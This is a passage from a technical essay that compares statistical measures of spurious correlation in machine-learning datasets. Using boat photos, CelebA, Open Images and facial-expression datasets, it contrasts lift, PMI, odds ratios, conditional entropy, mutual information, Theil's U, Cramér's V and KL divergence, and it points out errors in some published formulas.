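Z = (P(s, y) − P(s) × P(y)) / (min(P(s), P(y)) − P(s) × P(y)) = 0.035 / 0.045 = 0.778.

The table has 35 more boats on water than independence would give. The surplus could be at most 45, because only 50 photos show water. (For pairs that occur together less often than chance would predict, the formula divides the shortfall by the largest possible shortfall, and Z is negative.)

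Z equals the share of the maximum here because water is rarer than boats. If the class is rarer than the attribute value, Z equals the share of the maximum with the conditioning reversed, so anyone who has chosen to condition on the attribute should be careful with Z.

Finally, the odds ratio compares the odds of a boat on water, 40 to 10, with the odds of a boat on land, 60 to 890:

odds ratio = (40 × 890) / (10 × 60) = 59.3.

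The next table gives all of these for the photos and for the hair-colour task in CelebA, using the counts from *Mind the GAP*. About 15% of the people in that training set are blond.

| | Water and boat | Land and no boat | Man and not blond | Woman and blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(y given s) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Excess | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Share of the maximum | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
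| Lift | 8.0 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| PMI (bits) | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Ducher's Z | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Odds ratio | 59.3 | 59.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

For the photos, every correction except Z and the odds ratio scores water well above land. Z and the odds ratio always give the two pairs the same score in a table with two classes and two values, because once the totals are fixed, moving one photo into a cell changes the other three cells by the same amount. Neither measure can therefore show that water is the more informative background.

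All five measures allow for the base rate, but on CelebA they disagree about which correlation is stronger. The excess and the share of the maximum are higher for men without blond hair, while lift, PMI and normalised PMI are higher for blond women. The excess is the gain over the base rate in percentage points. Lift is the factor by which the base rate is multiplied, and a large factor is easier to reach when the base rate is low.

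Z is 0.86 for women and blond hair even though only 24% of the women are blond. Blond people are rarer than women in the dataset, so Z reflects how few of the blond people are men. That is useful to know about the dataset, but it is little help in judging whether "woman" is a good reason to predict "blond".

People who look for patterns in shopping data encountered these conflicts long ago. *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis* warns that practitioners tend to apply a measure without realising that another may suit their purpose better, and proposes choosing a measure by the properties the application needs.

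### Copied photos and irrelevant photos

One such property is that multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a constant should not change the measure. The earlier class-balancing example, which included every boat photo nine times, multiplied the boat column by nine. According to lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2010), most measures lack this property, but the odds ratio is an exception.

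Another property concerns cases in which neither item appears. According to *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013), a measure has "null invariance" if adding such cases does not change it. For the photos, this would mean adding, say, 9,000 pictures of empty fields. The effects on water and boat are as follows:

| | Original photos | Boats included nine times | 9,000 empty fields added |
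|---|---|---|---|
| P(boat given water) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Excess | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Share of the maximum | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Lift | 8.0 | 1.95 | 80 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Odds ratio | 59.3 | 59.3 | 659 |

Copying the boats makes the correlation look weaker on the excess and on lift, but stronger on the share of the maximum. The copies raise the base rate of boats to 0.50, so someone who guesses "boat" without looking is right half the time. The gain from seeing water is then smaller, but it is nearly all of the gain still possible. An auditor who balances the classes before reporting the lift will make most correlations with a rare class look weaker than they were.

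The odds ratio stays at 59.3, which makes it attractive for comparing datasets whose classes have been balanced differently. However, it doesn't show whether the shortcut would work. If the dataset had a hundred times as many boatless photos of both water and land, the odds ratio would still be 59.3, but only 4% of the water photos would have a boat. A model that answered "boat" whenever it detected water would be wrong on 96% of those photos. The odds ratio is also infinite if either of the conflicting cells is empty, as in the 100% version of Waterbirds.

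Ravuru and Srivastava deal with this by combining measures. They set a minimum odds ratio and can also discard a text pattern if P(y|s), which they call precision, is too low. They then score the remaining patterns by a weighted average of P(y|s), P(s|y) and the logarithm of the odds ratio. They search for patterns in 5,000 examples with balanced labels. Apart from sampling error, balancing the labels doesn't change the odds ratio, but it does change the precision, so part of their score depends on the balancing.

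The empty fields are an argument against correcting for base rates at all. They have nothing to do with boats or water, and adding them leaves both conditional probabilities unchanged, yet lift goes up tenfold. The Helsinki slides recommend null invariance for shopping data, where the products a customer didn't buy don't matter. A boat classifier is different, because an empty field is a valid example of "no boat" and the model has to classify it. Still, the number of irrelevant photos in a large internet collection is close to arbitrary, so it seems safer to compare lifts within one dataset than between two. The excess changes less, because once a class is rare, making it rarer hardly affects the result of the subtraction.

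### Ten measures on Open Images

In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of measure matters in practice. They used Open Images, a collection of millions of photos with nearly 20,000 labels, from "car" to "blowing out candles". For each of ten measures of association, they calculated every label's association with "woman" and with "man", subtracted one from the other, and ranked the labels by the difference.

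The rankings fell into clusters. PMI, its variant PMI² and a log-likelihood ratio produced the same top 100 labels, and put more than 99% of pairs of labels in the same order. Another cluster consisted of demographic parity (P(label|woman) − P(label|man)) and two measures of overlap, the Jaccard index and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. These agreed on about 70 of their top 100 labels. The clusters agreed very little with each other. PMI² and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient shared only 7 of their top 100 labels.

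The agreement within the PMI cluster is less impressive than it looks. The gap in PMI is

log P(label|woman) − log P(label|man).

The log-likelihood version uses P(woman|label) and P(man|label) instead. By Bayes' rule, this adds the same constant to every label's gap. PMI² doubles the gap and adds another constant. All three measures therefore rank labels in the same order on any dataset, so their agreement isn't evidence that any of them is right.

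The more interesting difference is in which labels came out on top:

| Measure | Rarest label in the top 100 (images) | Commonest label in the top 100 (images) |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 15 | 10,551 |
| Demographic parity | 6,104 | 785,045 |
| Normalised PMI | 34 | 270,748 |

The labels most skewed towards women by demographic parity included "happiness", "smile" and "fashion", each on more than 100,000 images. The most skewed by PMI included "treggings", on 126 images, and "Dido flip", a hairstyle, on 140. The most skewed by normalised PMI included both common and rare labels, such as "long hair", on 56,832 images, and "Dido flip".

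The reason is again that one measure subtracts and the other divides. If a label appears on 1% of the photos of women and 0.1% of the photos of men, the ratio is 10 but the difference is only 0.009. A label on 50% of the photos of women and 40% of those of men has a ratio of just 1.25 but a difference of 0.10. Small counts make the ratios even more extreme. Some labels in the PMI list occurred with one of the genders in only one image, so one more such image would have halved the ratio.

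Aka and colleagues recommend normalised PMI because it picks up skewed labels at all frequencies. They considered sorting the labels into frequency bands and using PMI within each, but each band would need its own threshold. They describe their result as somewhat surprising, because in theory the gap in normalised PMI depends on how common a label is, while the gap in PMI doesn't. That dependence turned out to offset the noise in the rare labels.

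That is a good reason to use normalised PMI to list labels for inspection. It is not evidence that the list is in the right order, because nobody had an independent ranking of how biased the labels were. The experiment also doesn't test the correction for a label's base rate. Each gap compares women and men on the same label, so P(label) cancels whether the gap is computed with PMI or with the excess.

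Aka and colleagues also ran the comparison on labels predicted by a classifier, including "man" and "woman". Their method was meant to avoid human annotation, but as a result the counts contain the classifier's own errors and biases as well as those in the photos. They leave open whether normalised PMI is as useful when there are only a few labels, as in loan decisions.

Researchers who audit text have the same trouble with rare items. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) notes that a strict ranking by PMI would return words that occur only once, and that earlier researchers excluded them with arbitrary cut-offs. It uses a significance test instead. Another remedy is local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by the frequency of the pair. This gives 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 bits for water and boat and about 0.05 for land and no boat, which reduces a fiftyfold difference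 in PMI to a little over twofold. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) objects that this favours common terms too much, and weights PMI by the logarithm of the count instead.

### Which base rate?

All the corrections above start from the dataset's own base rate, whereas Gardner and colleagues start from a uniform one. They argue that in a problem that requires understanding language, no single word should give any information about the label, so P(y|word) should be the same for every class. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually goes with praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not decide by that word alone.

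Gardner and colleagues apply a uniform baseline to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, and measure how far P(y|word) is from one third. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) uses the same baseline to decide which training examples to discard. SNLI's labels are balanced, so the dataset's own base rates are also one third and the choice of baseline makes no difference. Gardner and colleagues point out that, for this reason, ranking SNLI words by PMI is the same as ranking them by P(y|word).

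The original flaw returns when the classes are unequal. P(boat|water) exceeds the uniform rate of one half by 0.30 and P(no boat|land) exceeds it by 0.44, so land again looks like the stronger clue. Even an attribute unrelated to boats would look suspicious. If photos taken on a Tuesday had boats as often as the rest, P(no boat|Tuesday) would be 0.90, which is 0.40 above the uniform rate.

One can defend the uniform baseline on the ground that the dataset's base rate may itself be an accident. Gardner and colleagues model how a bias could arise when people write or select examples. The process starts with both labels equally likely for a given word. The person then rejects a fraction r of the examples in which the word appears with the "wrong" label and draws again. The result is

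P(y|word) = 1 / (2 − r),

so rejecting half of them raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67. But nothing in this story requires an even start. If the label's true rate were 0.10, the same behaviour would raise it to 0.18, and 0.10 would be the natural baseline for detecting the bias.

Sometimes there is no dataset to take a base rate from, as when FitBERT chooses a pronoun to go with an occupation and there are no correct answers to count. Wang and Russakovsky scored the same FitBERT outputs against several baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", and 0.091 with "they" as a third option. It was 0.037 against the frequencies in Wikipedia, with a margin of error almost as large, and −0.125 against American labour statistics. The choice of baseline alone changed the result from a strong bias to the opposite. Wang and Russakovsky warn against concluding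 from the last figure that the model is fair, and say that the right baseline depends on what the model is for.

For a classifier trained on a given dataset, the baseline should be the dataset's own base rate. A model can learn that most photos have no boat without looking at the background, so a measure of the background's influence shouldn't count what the model gains from knowing that. The uniform rate suits someone who is designing a test and also wants blind guessing to fail, but they would do better to balance the classes first, which makes the two baselines the same.

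Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to defining spuriousness by correlation at all, whatever the baseline. He criticises the definition that Gardner and colleagues propose, but not because its baseline is uniform. He remarks that one could replace uniformity with independence without affecting their claims.

He argues this using an artificial grammar for short restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a dish, a verb phrase and a description, as in "the pizza turned out to be delicious". Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The dish is then informative about the sentiment, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" would not change whether a sentence is positive. Researchers want to remove this kind of correlation.

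Now suppose that reviewers use negation half the time, whatever their opinion. "Delicious" appears as often in "isn't delicious" as in "is delicious", so P(positive|delicious) is 0.50, and no measure in this section shows an association between the word and the label. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of any of these sentences. We therefore can't infer whether a word affects the label from whether the two are correlated.

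Eisenstein adds that complete independence requires an exact balance of dishes, negations and descriptions, and that richer grammars require even more coincidences of this kind. Nearly every word will be somewhat informative, so people have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations matter. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that, in language tasks, correlated features that affect the label are more common than purely irrelevant ones.

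In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) doubt that a uniform rate is a good goal. In their smallest training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the uniform standard, but a model could still memorise the four word pairs and fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave no information about the label to learn. They also think some of these correlations are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so.

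Wu and colleagues show the drawbacks of enforcing the uniform standard. They trained a language model to write new SNLI examples, but their filter would have discarded about 85% of them. They then trained the model to avoid the patterns that the filter targets, filtered both its output and the original data, and trained a standard classifier on the result. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on SNLI-hard, a test set without the examples that a model can solve from the second sentence alone, but fell from 90.5% to 88.1% on the ordinary test set. They had limited the filter to features that they considered irrelevant to the task, such as the length of the second sentence, but these also included every individual word and every pair of adjacent words.

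## What does conditional entropy capture, and what does it miss?

Most of the measures so far score one attribute value and one class at a time. Conditional entropy, H(Y|S), reduces the whole joint table to a single number, the average uncertainty about the target Y that remains once we know the attribute S.

Nam and colleagues use it to define a biased dataset. They describe each input as a set of attributes, one of which is the target y, and they set two conditions. First, some other attribute a_b must be so closely tied to the target that

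H(y|a_b) ≈ 0.

Second, some decision rule outside the set the designer intended must classify a_b correctly. In Colored MNIST, a_b is the colour, which a model can easily learn to recognise.

Without the second condition, every dataset would count as biased. Each photo in a collection has its own file name, which determines its label, so the conditional entropy of the label given the file name is zero. The second condition excludes the file name because a classifier that receives only pixels can't recover it.

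Nam and colleagues don't specify how close to zero is close enough. For ten equal classes, the score has two parts: the uncertainty about whether a sample is aligned, and, if it isn't, the uncertainty about which of the other nine classes it belongs to. With 95% of the samples aligned,

H(Y|S) = 0.2864 + 0.05 × log₂ 9 = 0.445 bits,

and with 99.5% aligned it is 0.061 bits. The entropy of ten equal classes is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so both figures are small by comparison.

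### The calculation for the photos

Conditional entropy takes the entropy of the target separately for each value and then averages, weighting each value by its base rate. For the 1,000 photos,

H(Y|water) = −0.80 log₂ 0.80 − 0.20 log₂ 0.20 = 0.722 bits,

H(Y|land) = −0.063 log₂ 0.063 − 0.937 log₂ 0.937 = 0.340 bits, and

H(Y|S) = 0.05 × 0.722 + 0.95 × 0.340 = 0.359 bits.

Someone who doesn't know the background faces an uncertainty of H(Y) = 0.469 bits.

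For a classifier trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method, conditional entropy is the lowest average training loss that the shortcut can reach by itself. A model that ignores the photos and always gives boats a probability of 0.10 has an average loss of 0.469 bits. A model that detects only the background does best by giving boats a probability of 0.80 on water and 0.063 on land, which lowers the average loss to 0.359 bits.

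That makes it more sensitive than accuracy. In the hair-colour task from CelebA, most of the women and nearly all of the men are not blond, so the best guess is "not blond" for everyone. Knowing a person's gender doesn't improve accuracy, but it reduces the best possible loss from 0.608 to 0.524 bits, because a model can be much more confident about the men.

### The missing base rate

Suppose 10% of the samples in a dataset are positive, and an attribute S is independent of the label Y. Knowing S doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|S) = H(Y) = 0.469 bits. Now suppose another dataset has two equally common classes, and the attribute matches the class in 90% of samples. For each value of the attribute, one class has a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.10, so H(Y|S) is again 0.469 bits. Conditional entropy can therefore be the same for a dataset with no spurious correlation and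 one with a strong spurious correlation.

The flaw gets worse as the class gets rarer. If one scan in a thousand shows a disease, an unrelated attribute scores 0.011 bits. That is much closer to zero than the 0.061 bits that Colored MNIST scores when 99.5% of its samples are aligned.

Kuang and colleagues nevertheless credit the measure with accounting for base rates. They define it as the raw conditional entropy, with values close to 0 indicating a strong correlation. Later they write that it satisfies their requirements, including the one about base rates, and describe it as the entropy difference between the conditional and the marginal distribution. That description fits H(Y) − H(Y|S), which is a different quantity from the one they defined. (Another of their requirements is that a measure should score each value separately, and they themselves class conditional entropy as a measure of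 the whole attribute. As defined, it meets only the requirement to condition on the spurious attribute.)

The flaw doesn't affect the rankings when an auditor compares several attributes of one dataset against the same target, because H(Y) is the same for every attribute and subtracting it wouldn't change their order. The definition also works for the datasets Nam and colleagues built, because the classes are about equally common. It fails when someone compares datasets or targets with different base rates, or applies a fixed cut-off to all of them.

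### Mutual information and Theil's U

The simplest repair is to subtract. The result is the mutual information,

I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) = 0.469 − 0.359 = 0.110 bits.

The mutual information between the target and an attribute, such as the background, is the target's entropy minus its conditional entropy given the attribute. It is zero if the two are independent and positive otherwise. It is also the most that a model can reduce its cross-entropy loss by using the background in addition to base rates.

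Mutual information is the same in both directions. The entropy of the background is 0.286 bits, and knowing whether there is a boat reduces it to 0.176 bits, again a difference of 0.110. Conditional entropy is not symmetric. For the photos, H(S|Y) is only half of H(Y|S), mainly because so few of them show water that the background is easy to guess anyway.

Mutual information can't exceed H(Y), so a target with many equal classes can reach a much higher score than a target with one rare class. Dividing by H(Y) puts every target on a scale from 0 to 1. Statisticians call the result the uncertainty coefficient or Theil's U, after the economist Henri Theil. (*Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) avoids the second name on the ground that an original source for it is hard to find.) The coefficient has a direction, because one can divide by the entropy of either variable:

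U(Y|S) = 0.110 / 0.469 = 0.235, and

U(S|Y) = 0.110 / 0.286 = 0.384.

Knowing the background removes 23.5% of the uncertainty about the boat label, while knowing the label removes 38.4% of the uncertainty about the background. The first figure is the relevant one for a boat classifier, for the same reason that P(y|s) was.

The next table compares the measures on several datasets, using the published counts for Waterbirds and CelebA. Entropies are in bits.

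| | Entropy of target | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | U of target given attribute | U of attribute given target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.384 |
| 10% positives, unrelated attribute | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal classes, 90% aligned | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Ten equal classes, 95% aligned | 3.322 | 0.445 | 2.877 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
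| Waterbirds | 0.782 | 0.243 | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.653 |
| CelebA, hair colour and gender | 0.608 | 0.524 | 0.084 | 0.138 | 0.085 |

Raw conditional entropy ranks the photos as more biased than a ten-class benchmark with 95% alignment. Mutual information reverses that order, but part of the benchmark's higher score comes from its ten classes, which allow more uncertainty about the label. U(Y|S) gives the most plausible ranking, with the deliberately biased datasets at the top and CelebA well below.

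Balancing the classes by including every boat photo nine times, as in the earlier example, raises raw conditional entropy from 0.359 to 0.797 bits, which would normally indicate a weaker correlation. Mutual information rises from 0.110 to 0.203 bits, while U(Y|S) falls from 0.235 to 0.203. So U is fairly stable here, but it still depends on the class proportions.

U(Y|S) can also be modest when one value of S predicts Y very reliably. If all 50 water photos had boats, U(Y|S) would still be only 0.40, because it averages over all the photos and water photos are rare.

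### Checking the formula for U

Software packages agree on the normalisation. TorchMetrics' *Theil's U*, a page of documentation for a machine-learning library, gives

U(X|Y) = (H(X) − H(X|Y)) / H(X),

so the same variable appears in the numerator's first term and in the denominator. DescTools' *Uncertainty Coefficient*, from a package for the statistical language R, describes U in the same way, as the share of one variable's entropy that the other explains. (The TorchMetrics page also contains an unintended warning about small samples. Its example compares two unrelated lists of ten random digits and gets a U of 0.85.)

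Dominguez-Catena and colleagues print a different formula. For two variables P₁ and P₂, they give

U(P₁ → P₂) = (H(P₁) − H(P₁|P₂)) / H(P₂).

The numerator is the reduction in uncertainty about P₁, but the denominator is the entropy of P₂. If P₁ is the background and P₂ is the label, the formula gives 0.110 / 0.469 = 0.235. The label removes 0.384 of the uncertainty about the background, but a reader who goes by the numerator would take that share to be 0.235. If P₁ is the label and P₂ is the background, the formula gives 0.384, while the background removes 0.235 of the uncertainty about the label.

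A more charitable reading is that the arrow could mean "P₁ predicts P₂". If so, 0.235 is correct, since the background removes 23.5% of the uncertainty about boats. The numerator is then written for the wrong direction, but its value is the same because mutual information is symmetric. Under either reading, the result stays between 0 and 1, so no impossible value would reveal the problem. Anyone comparing their own results with these should check which entropy is in the denominator.

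The mix-up probably matters little for their conclusions. They measured how closely age, race and gender are associated with the labelled emotion in 20 facial-expression datasets, and calculated U in both directions. The two versions ranked the datasets similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This was the lowest agreement between any two of the six measures of overall association they compared.

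They did find that U gave very low values, which they took as a sign of low sensitivity. They recommend Cramér's V instead, a measure based on the chi-squared test that also runs from 0 to 1. For the photos, V is 0.54, more than twice U(Y|S). But the gap is mostly a difference in scale. When dependence is weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of V, and squaring a small number makes it much smaller. With two equal classes and 55% of the samples aligned, V is 0.10 and U is 0.007. Users of U need to know that a value of 0.01 can reflect a real association, but such low values don't necessarily make its ranking of datasets worse.

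Other normalisations are also used. *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* gives a symmetric version of U, which divides twice the mutual information by the sum of the two entropies and comes to 0.291 for the photos. This version reaches 1 only if every row and column of the table has exactly one non-zero cell. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also use a normalised mutual information that divides by the joint entropy, which gives 0.171. A paper can therefore report the same 0.110 bits as 0.171, 0.235, 0.291 or 0.384, depending on the normalisation.

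### When the classes swap places

Kuang and colleagues have a further objection, which would apply even after the subtraction. Two distributions can have the same entropy and still be very different. Suppose that the base rates of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, and that among samples with a certain value they are 0.2 and 0.8. The entropy is 0.722 bits in both cases, so the entropy reduction is zero. The value has turned the common class into the rare one, however, and the KL divergence registers this:

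0.2 × log₂ (0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log₂ (0.8/0.2) = 1.2 bits.

This objection to using entropy reduction for a single value is sound, but Kuang and colleagues direct it at conditional entropy for the whole attribute, where it fails. The class proportions among samples with each value must average to the base rates, so if one value swaps the two classes' proportions, other values must shift the balance the other way.

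For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 samples have the value that swaps the classes, 50 from the common class and 200 from the rare one. The common class has 800 samples, so the other 750 samples all belong to it. The entropy reduction is zero for the first value and 0.722 bits for the second, which leaves no uncertainty. The average is 0.75 × 0.722 = 0.541 bits, which is far from zero. The KL divergences for the two values are 1.2 and 0.322 bits, and their average is also 0.541 bits (0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.322).

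The two averages always agree. With the conditional distribution placed first, the average KL divergence from the base rates is

Σ P(s) Σ P(y|s) log₂ (P(y|s) / P(y)),

where the first sum runs over values and the second over classes. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The one with log₂ P(y|s) is −H(Y|S). In the other, the average of P(y|s) over all the values is simply P(y), so that term becomes −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), which is H(Y). The total is H(Y) − H(Y|S), the mutual information. (The order of the two distributions is essential here. Kuang and colleagues put the base rates first in their own measure, and the identity doesn't hold for that version.)

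So if H(Y|S) equals H(Y), every one of the KL divergences must be zero and the attribute is independent of the target. An attribute can't have a large influence on the classes and escape mutual information altogether. What differs between the two measures is how they divide the total among the values:

| | Share of data | Entropy reduction (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap example: first value | 0.25 | 0 | 1.20 |
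| Swap example: second value | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Photos: water | 0.05 | −0.25 | 1.97 |
| Photos: land | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| CelebA: women | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| CelebA: men | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The two measures divide the mutual information in the photos very differently. Under KL divergence, water accounts for 89% of it, even though water appears in only 5% of the photos. Under entropy reduction, land accounts for more than all of it, because water's contribution is negative. Most photos have no boat, so someone who hasn't seen the background can already be fairly sure there isn't one. Learning that a photo shows water gives them good reason to expect a boat, but leaves them less certain than before.

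The gap between the two measures for a single value is

KL divergence − entropy reduction = Σ (P(y|s) − P(y)) × (−log₂ P(y)).

The last factor is larger for rarer classes, so the gap is positive when a value makes rare classes more likely. For water, the gap is 0.70 × 3.32 − 0.70 × 0.15, or 2.22 bits. If all classes are equally common, the last factor is the same for each and the gap is zero. It therefore makes no difference which of the two a researcher uses on a balanced benchmark, even for single values.

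KL divergence doesn't identify the favoured class either. With two equally common classes, a value gets 0.53 bits whether it makes the first class 90% likely or the second. The conditional probabilities are needed to tell which class it favours.

### The case for entropy reduction

Neuroscientists faced the same choice when measuring how much a single response of a nerve cell reveals about what an animal is seeing. They usually used the KL divergence. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, object that it is not additive, meaning that the amounts of information from successive observations don't add up to the amount from all of them together. They propose using the entropy reduction instead and prove that it is the only additive measure.

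Suppose that a photo of water also shows ducks, and that among water photos with ducks the probability of a boat is back to its base rate of 0.10. The entropy reductions are −0.25 bits for the water and +0.25 bits for the ducks, which add up to zero. The KL divergences are 1.97 bits for the water and 1.65 bits for the ducks, which add up to 3.62 bits, even though the initial and final distributions are the same and the divergence between them is zero.

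The additive measure can take negative values. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, reports that Deweese and Meister also proved that KL divergence is the only decomposition of mutual information that is never negative, so no measure is both additive and non-negative. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) uses the non-negative one for its own theory.

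Bezzi also gives an example in which entropy reduction gives an odd ranking. A rat runs along a track with six positions while an electrode records a place cell, a nerve cell that fires when the animal is in a particular spot. In this idealised case, the cell is silent in five positions and fires at a variable rate in the sixth. Because silence is perfectly predictable, entropy reduction ranks the sixth position as the least informative if the firing rate there varies enough. The KL divergence ranks it as the most informative, which matches the intuition that the cell encodes that position.

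The same thing happens with water as with the sixth position. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of how nerve cells encode stimuli, describes the general pattern for a related measure. Early evidence for an unusual stimulus can increase an observer's uncertainty while making the true answer more probable. The measure then goes negative even though the observer's beliefs have improved.

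One could ignore the sign of the entropy change. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, which studies how relevant an answer is to a question, uses the absolute value because an answer that reduces certainty can still be relevant. For the photos, this gives 0.25 bits for water and 0.13 for land, so water scores higher. But the weighted average is then 0.135 bits instead of 0.110, so it no longer equals the mutual information. A value that swaps the classes' probabilities also still scores zero.

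The argument from additivity seems weak when the goal is to find values that a classifier might use as shortcuts. An auditor usually scores one attribute at a time and has no successive observations to add up. Water is dangerous because it changes the model's answer from "no boat" to "boat", and entropy reduction ranks it below land for that reason. Additivity matters more to an auditor who wants to divide the information in a single photo among several clues, such as the background, the weather and the ducks. But that auditor would still have to explain to readers why the strongest clue in the dataset has a negative score.

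## Should bias be measured for each value or for the whole attribute?

Conditional entropy and mutual information each give the background a single score, although water and land are very different clues. Kuang and colleagues argue that a measure should score each value separately. They observe that an attribute's values all predict their classes about equally well in the benchmarks, but vary greatly in how well they do so in found data. They support this with plots of four joint distributions: gender and skateboards in COCO, race and risk level in COMPAS, race and income in Adult (records from the 1994 US census), and age and creditworthiness in German Credit (1,000 people rated as good or bad risks). None of the four has the diagonal shape of a benchmark. CelebA has that shape when the target is heavy makeup, so found data are often, but not always, uneven.

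If there are only two values and two classes, how much the values differ depends on how common each value is. The proofs in the same paper contain an equation that, for the photos, becomes

excess of land = P(water) / P(land) × excess of water = 0.05 / 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.037.

The rarer value therefore always has the larger excess (gain over the base rate). This applies to benchmarks too. In Waterbirds, water raises the probability of a waterbird by 0.62, while land raises the probability of a landbird by only 0.22, because land is almost three times as common. The two backgrounds look similar only when compared by P(y|s) (0.85 for water, 0.98 for land) or by excess as a share of its maximum (0.81 and 0.93). The contrast between benchmarks and found data therefore depends partly on the measure.

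The equation also changes how one might describe the COCO example, where men outnumber women by more than 2 to 1. If gender is the attribute, the share of women pictured with skateboards must be more than twice as far below the average as the share of men is above it. Measured by the excess, "woman" is therefore a stronger clue than "man" to whether a skateboard is present.

With three or more values, the excesses for a class, weighted by how common each value is, still have to add up to zero. But one rare value can be a strong clue while all the others stay close to the base rate.

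### What an average hides

Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 photos show water, and 4 of those have a boat. The dataset still has 100 boats. P(boat|water) is still 0.80, but the mutual information between boats and the background falls from 0.110 to 0.010 bits. An auditor who ranked attributes by mutual information would probably never look at the background.

5 photos can't do much harm to average accuracy on similar data, but the weights in that average come from the training set. If somebody later uses the model at a harbour, most of the photos will contain water, and the same bias could do more harm.

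Two attributes can also get nearly the same score for different reasons. Suppose that half of the original photos were taken in summer and that all 100 boats are in that half. P(boat|summer) is then 0.20 and P(boat|winter) is zero, which gives 0.108 bits, almost the same score as the background. But a model that detected only the season would never have a good reason to answer "boat", because even in summer only one photo in five shows a boat. A model that detected water could answer "boat" and be correct four times in five.

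### Global and local metrics

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of 20 facial-expression datasets. A global metric gives one number for the association between a demographic attribute and the target. A local metric gives one number for each pairing of a group with a class, such as women and happy faces. Local metrics score each cell of the joint table, so they are more detailed than the per-value scores Kuang and colleagues ask for.

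The global metric they recommend is Cramér's V. It starts from the chi-squared statistic, which compares the count in each cell, n(s, y), with the count E(s, y) that independence would give:

χ² = Σ (n(s, y) − E(s, y))² / E(s, y)

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the size of the dataset and m is the number of values or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. V is 0 under independence and at most 1. For the photos, the expected counts are 5, 45, 95 and 855, and each actual count is 35 away from its expected one, so

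χ² = 35² × (1/5 + 1/45 + 1/95 + 1/855) = 286.5, and

V = √(286.5 / 1,000) = 0.535.

This is above 0.5, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' threshold for a strong association when m is 2. For larger tables, they divide the thresholds by √(m − 1). Boats on water contribute 245 of the 286.5, but the total doesn't show that.

The six global metrics in their study ranked the 20 datasets similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.91 or more. None of the associations was strong by the thresholds for V. They also ranked all the pairings within each dataset by two local metrics, normalised PMI and Ducher's Z, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.96.

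They prefer Z because it treats rare pairings more sensibly. In the FER+ dataset, the "disgust" class had no faces of people over 70, and the "fear" class had very few. The shortage in "disgust" scored −1 on both measures, but the shortage in "fear" scored −0.22 on normalised PMI and −0.9 on Z.

Some of this agreement follows from the formulas. V and two of the other global metrics depend on the counts only through χ²/n, so they must rank tables of the same size identically. Normalised PMI and Z always have the same sign. The study never compared global metrics with local ones, so it can't show how much an auditor who looks at V alone will miss.

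*Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for AffectNet, a collection of faces from the internet, using a second model to estimate each person's gender. The 282,853 training images are almost evenly split between women and men, and Cramér's V for gender and emotion is 0.19. But women are 28% of the angry faces, 60% of the happy ones and 49% of the fearful ones. By these counts, angry faces account for 46% of χ², although they are only 9% of the images, and fearful faces account for almost none. One has to look at each combination of gender and emotion to see this. Separate scores for women and men would not reveal it, because the two groups are about the same size and the shifts for one mirror those for the other.

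An artificial dataset in *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) is more extreme. All 680 of its angry faces are white and none of its 1,820 sad faces are. Each of the other emotions is split equally among five racial groups. V is only 0.23, partly because these balanced emotions make up 83% of the images. In their experiments with datasets of this kind, the trained model picked up the bias more strongly when it affected several emotions at once. They say current dataset metrics fail to capture this effect.

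### Merging and splitting values

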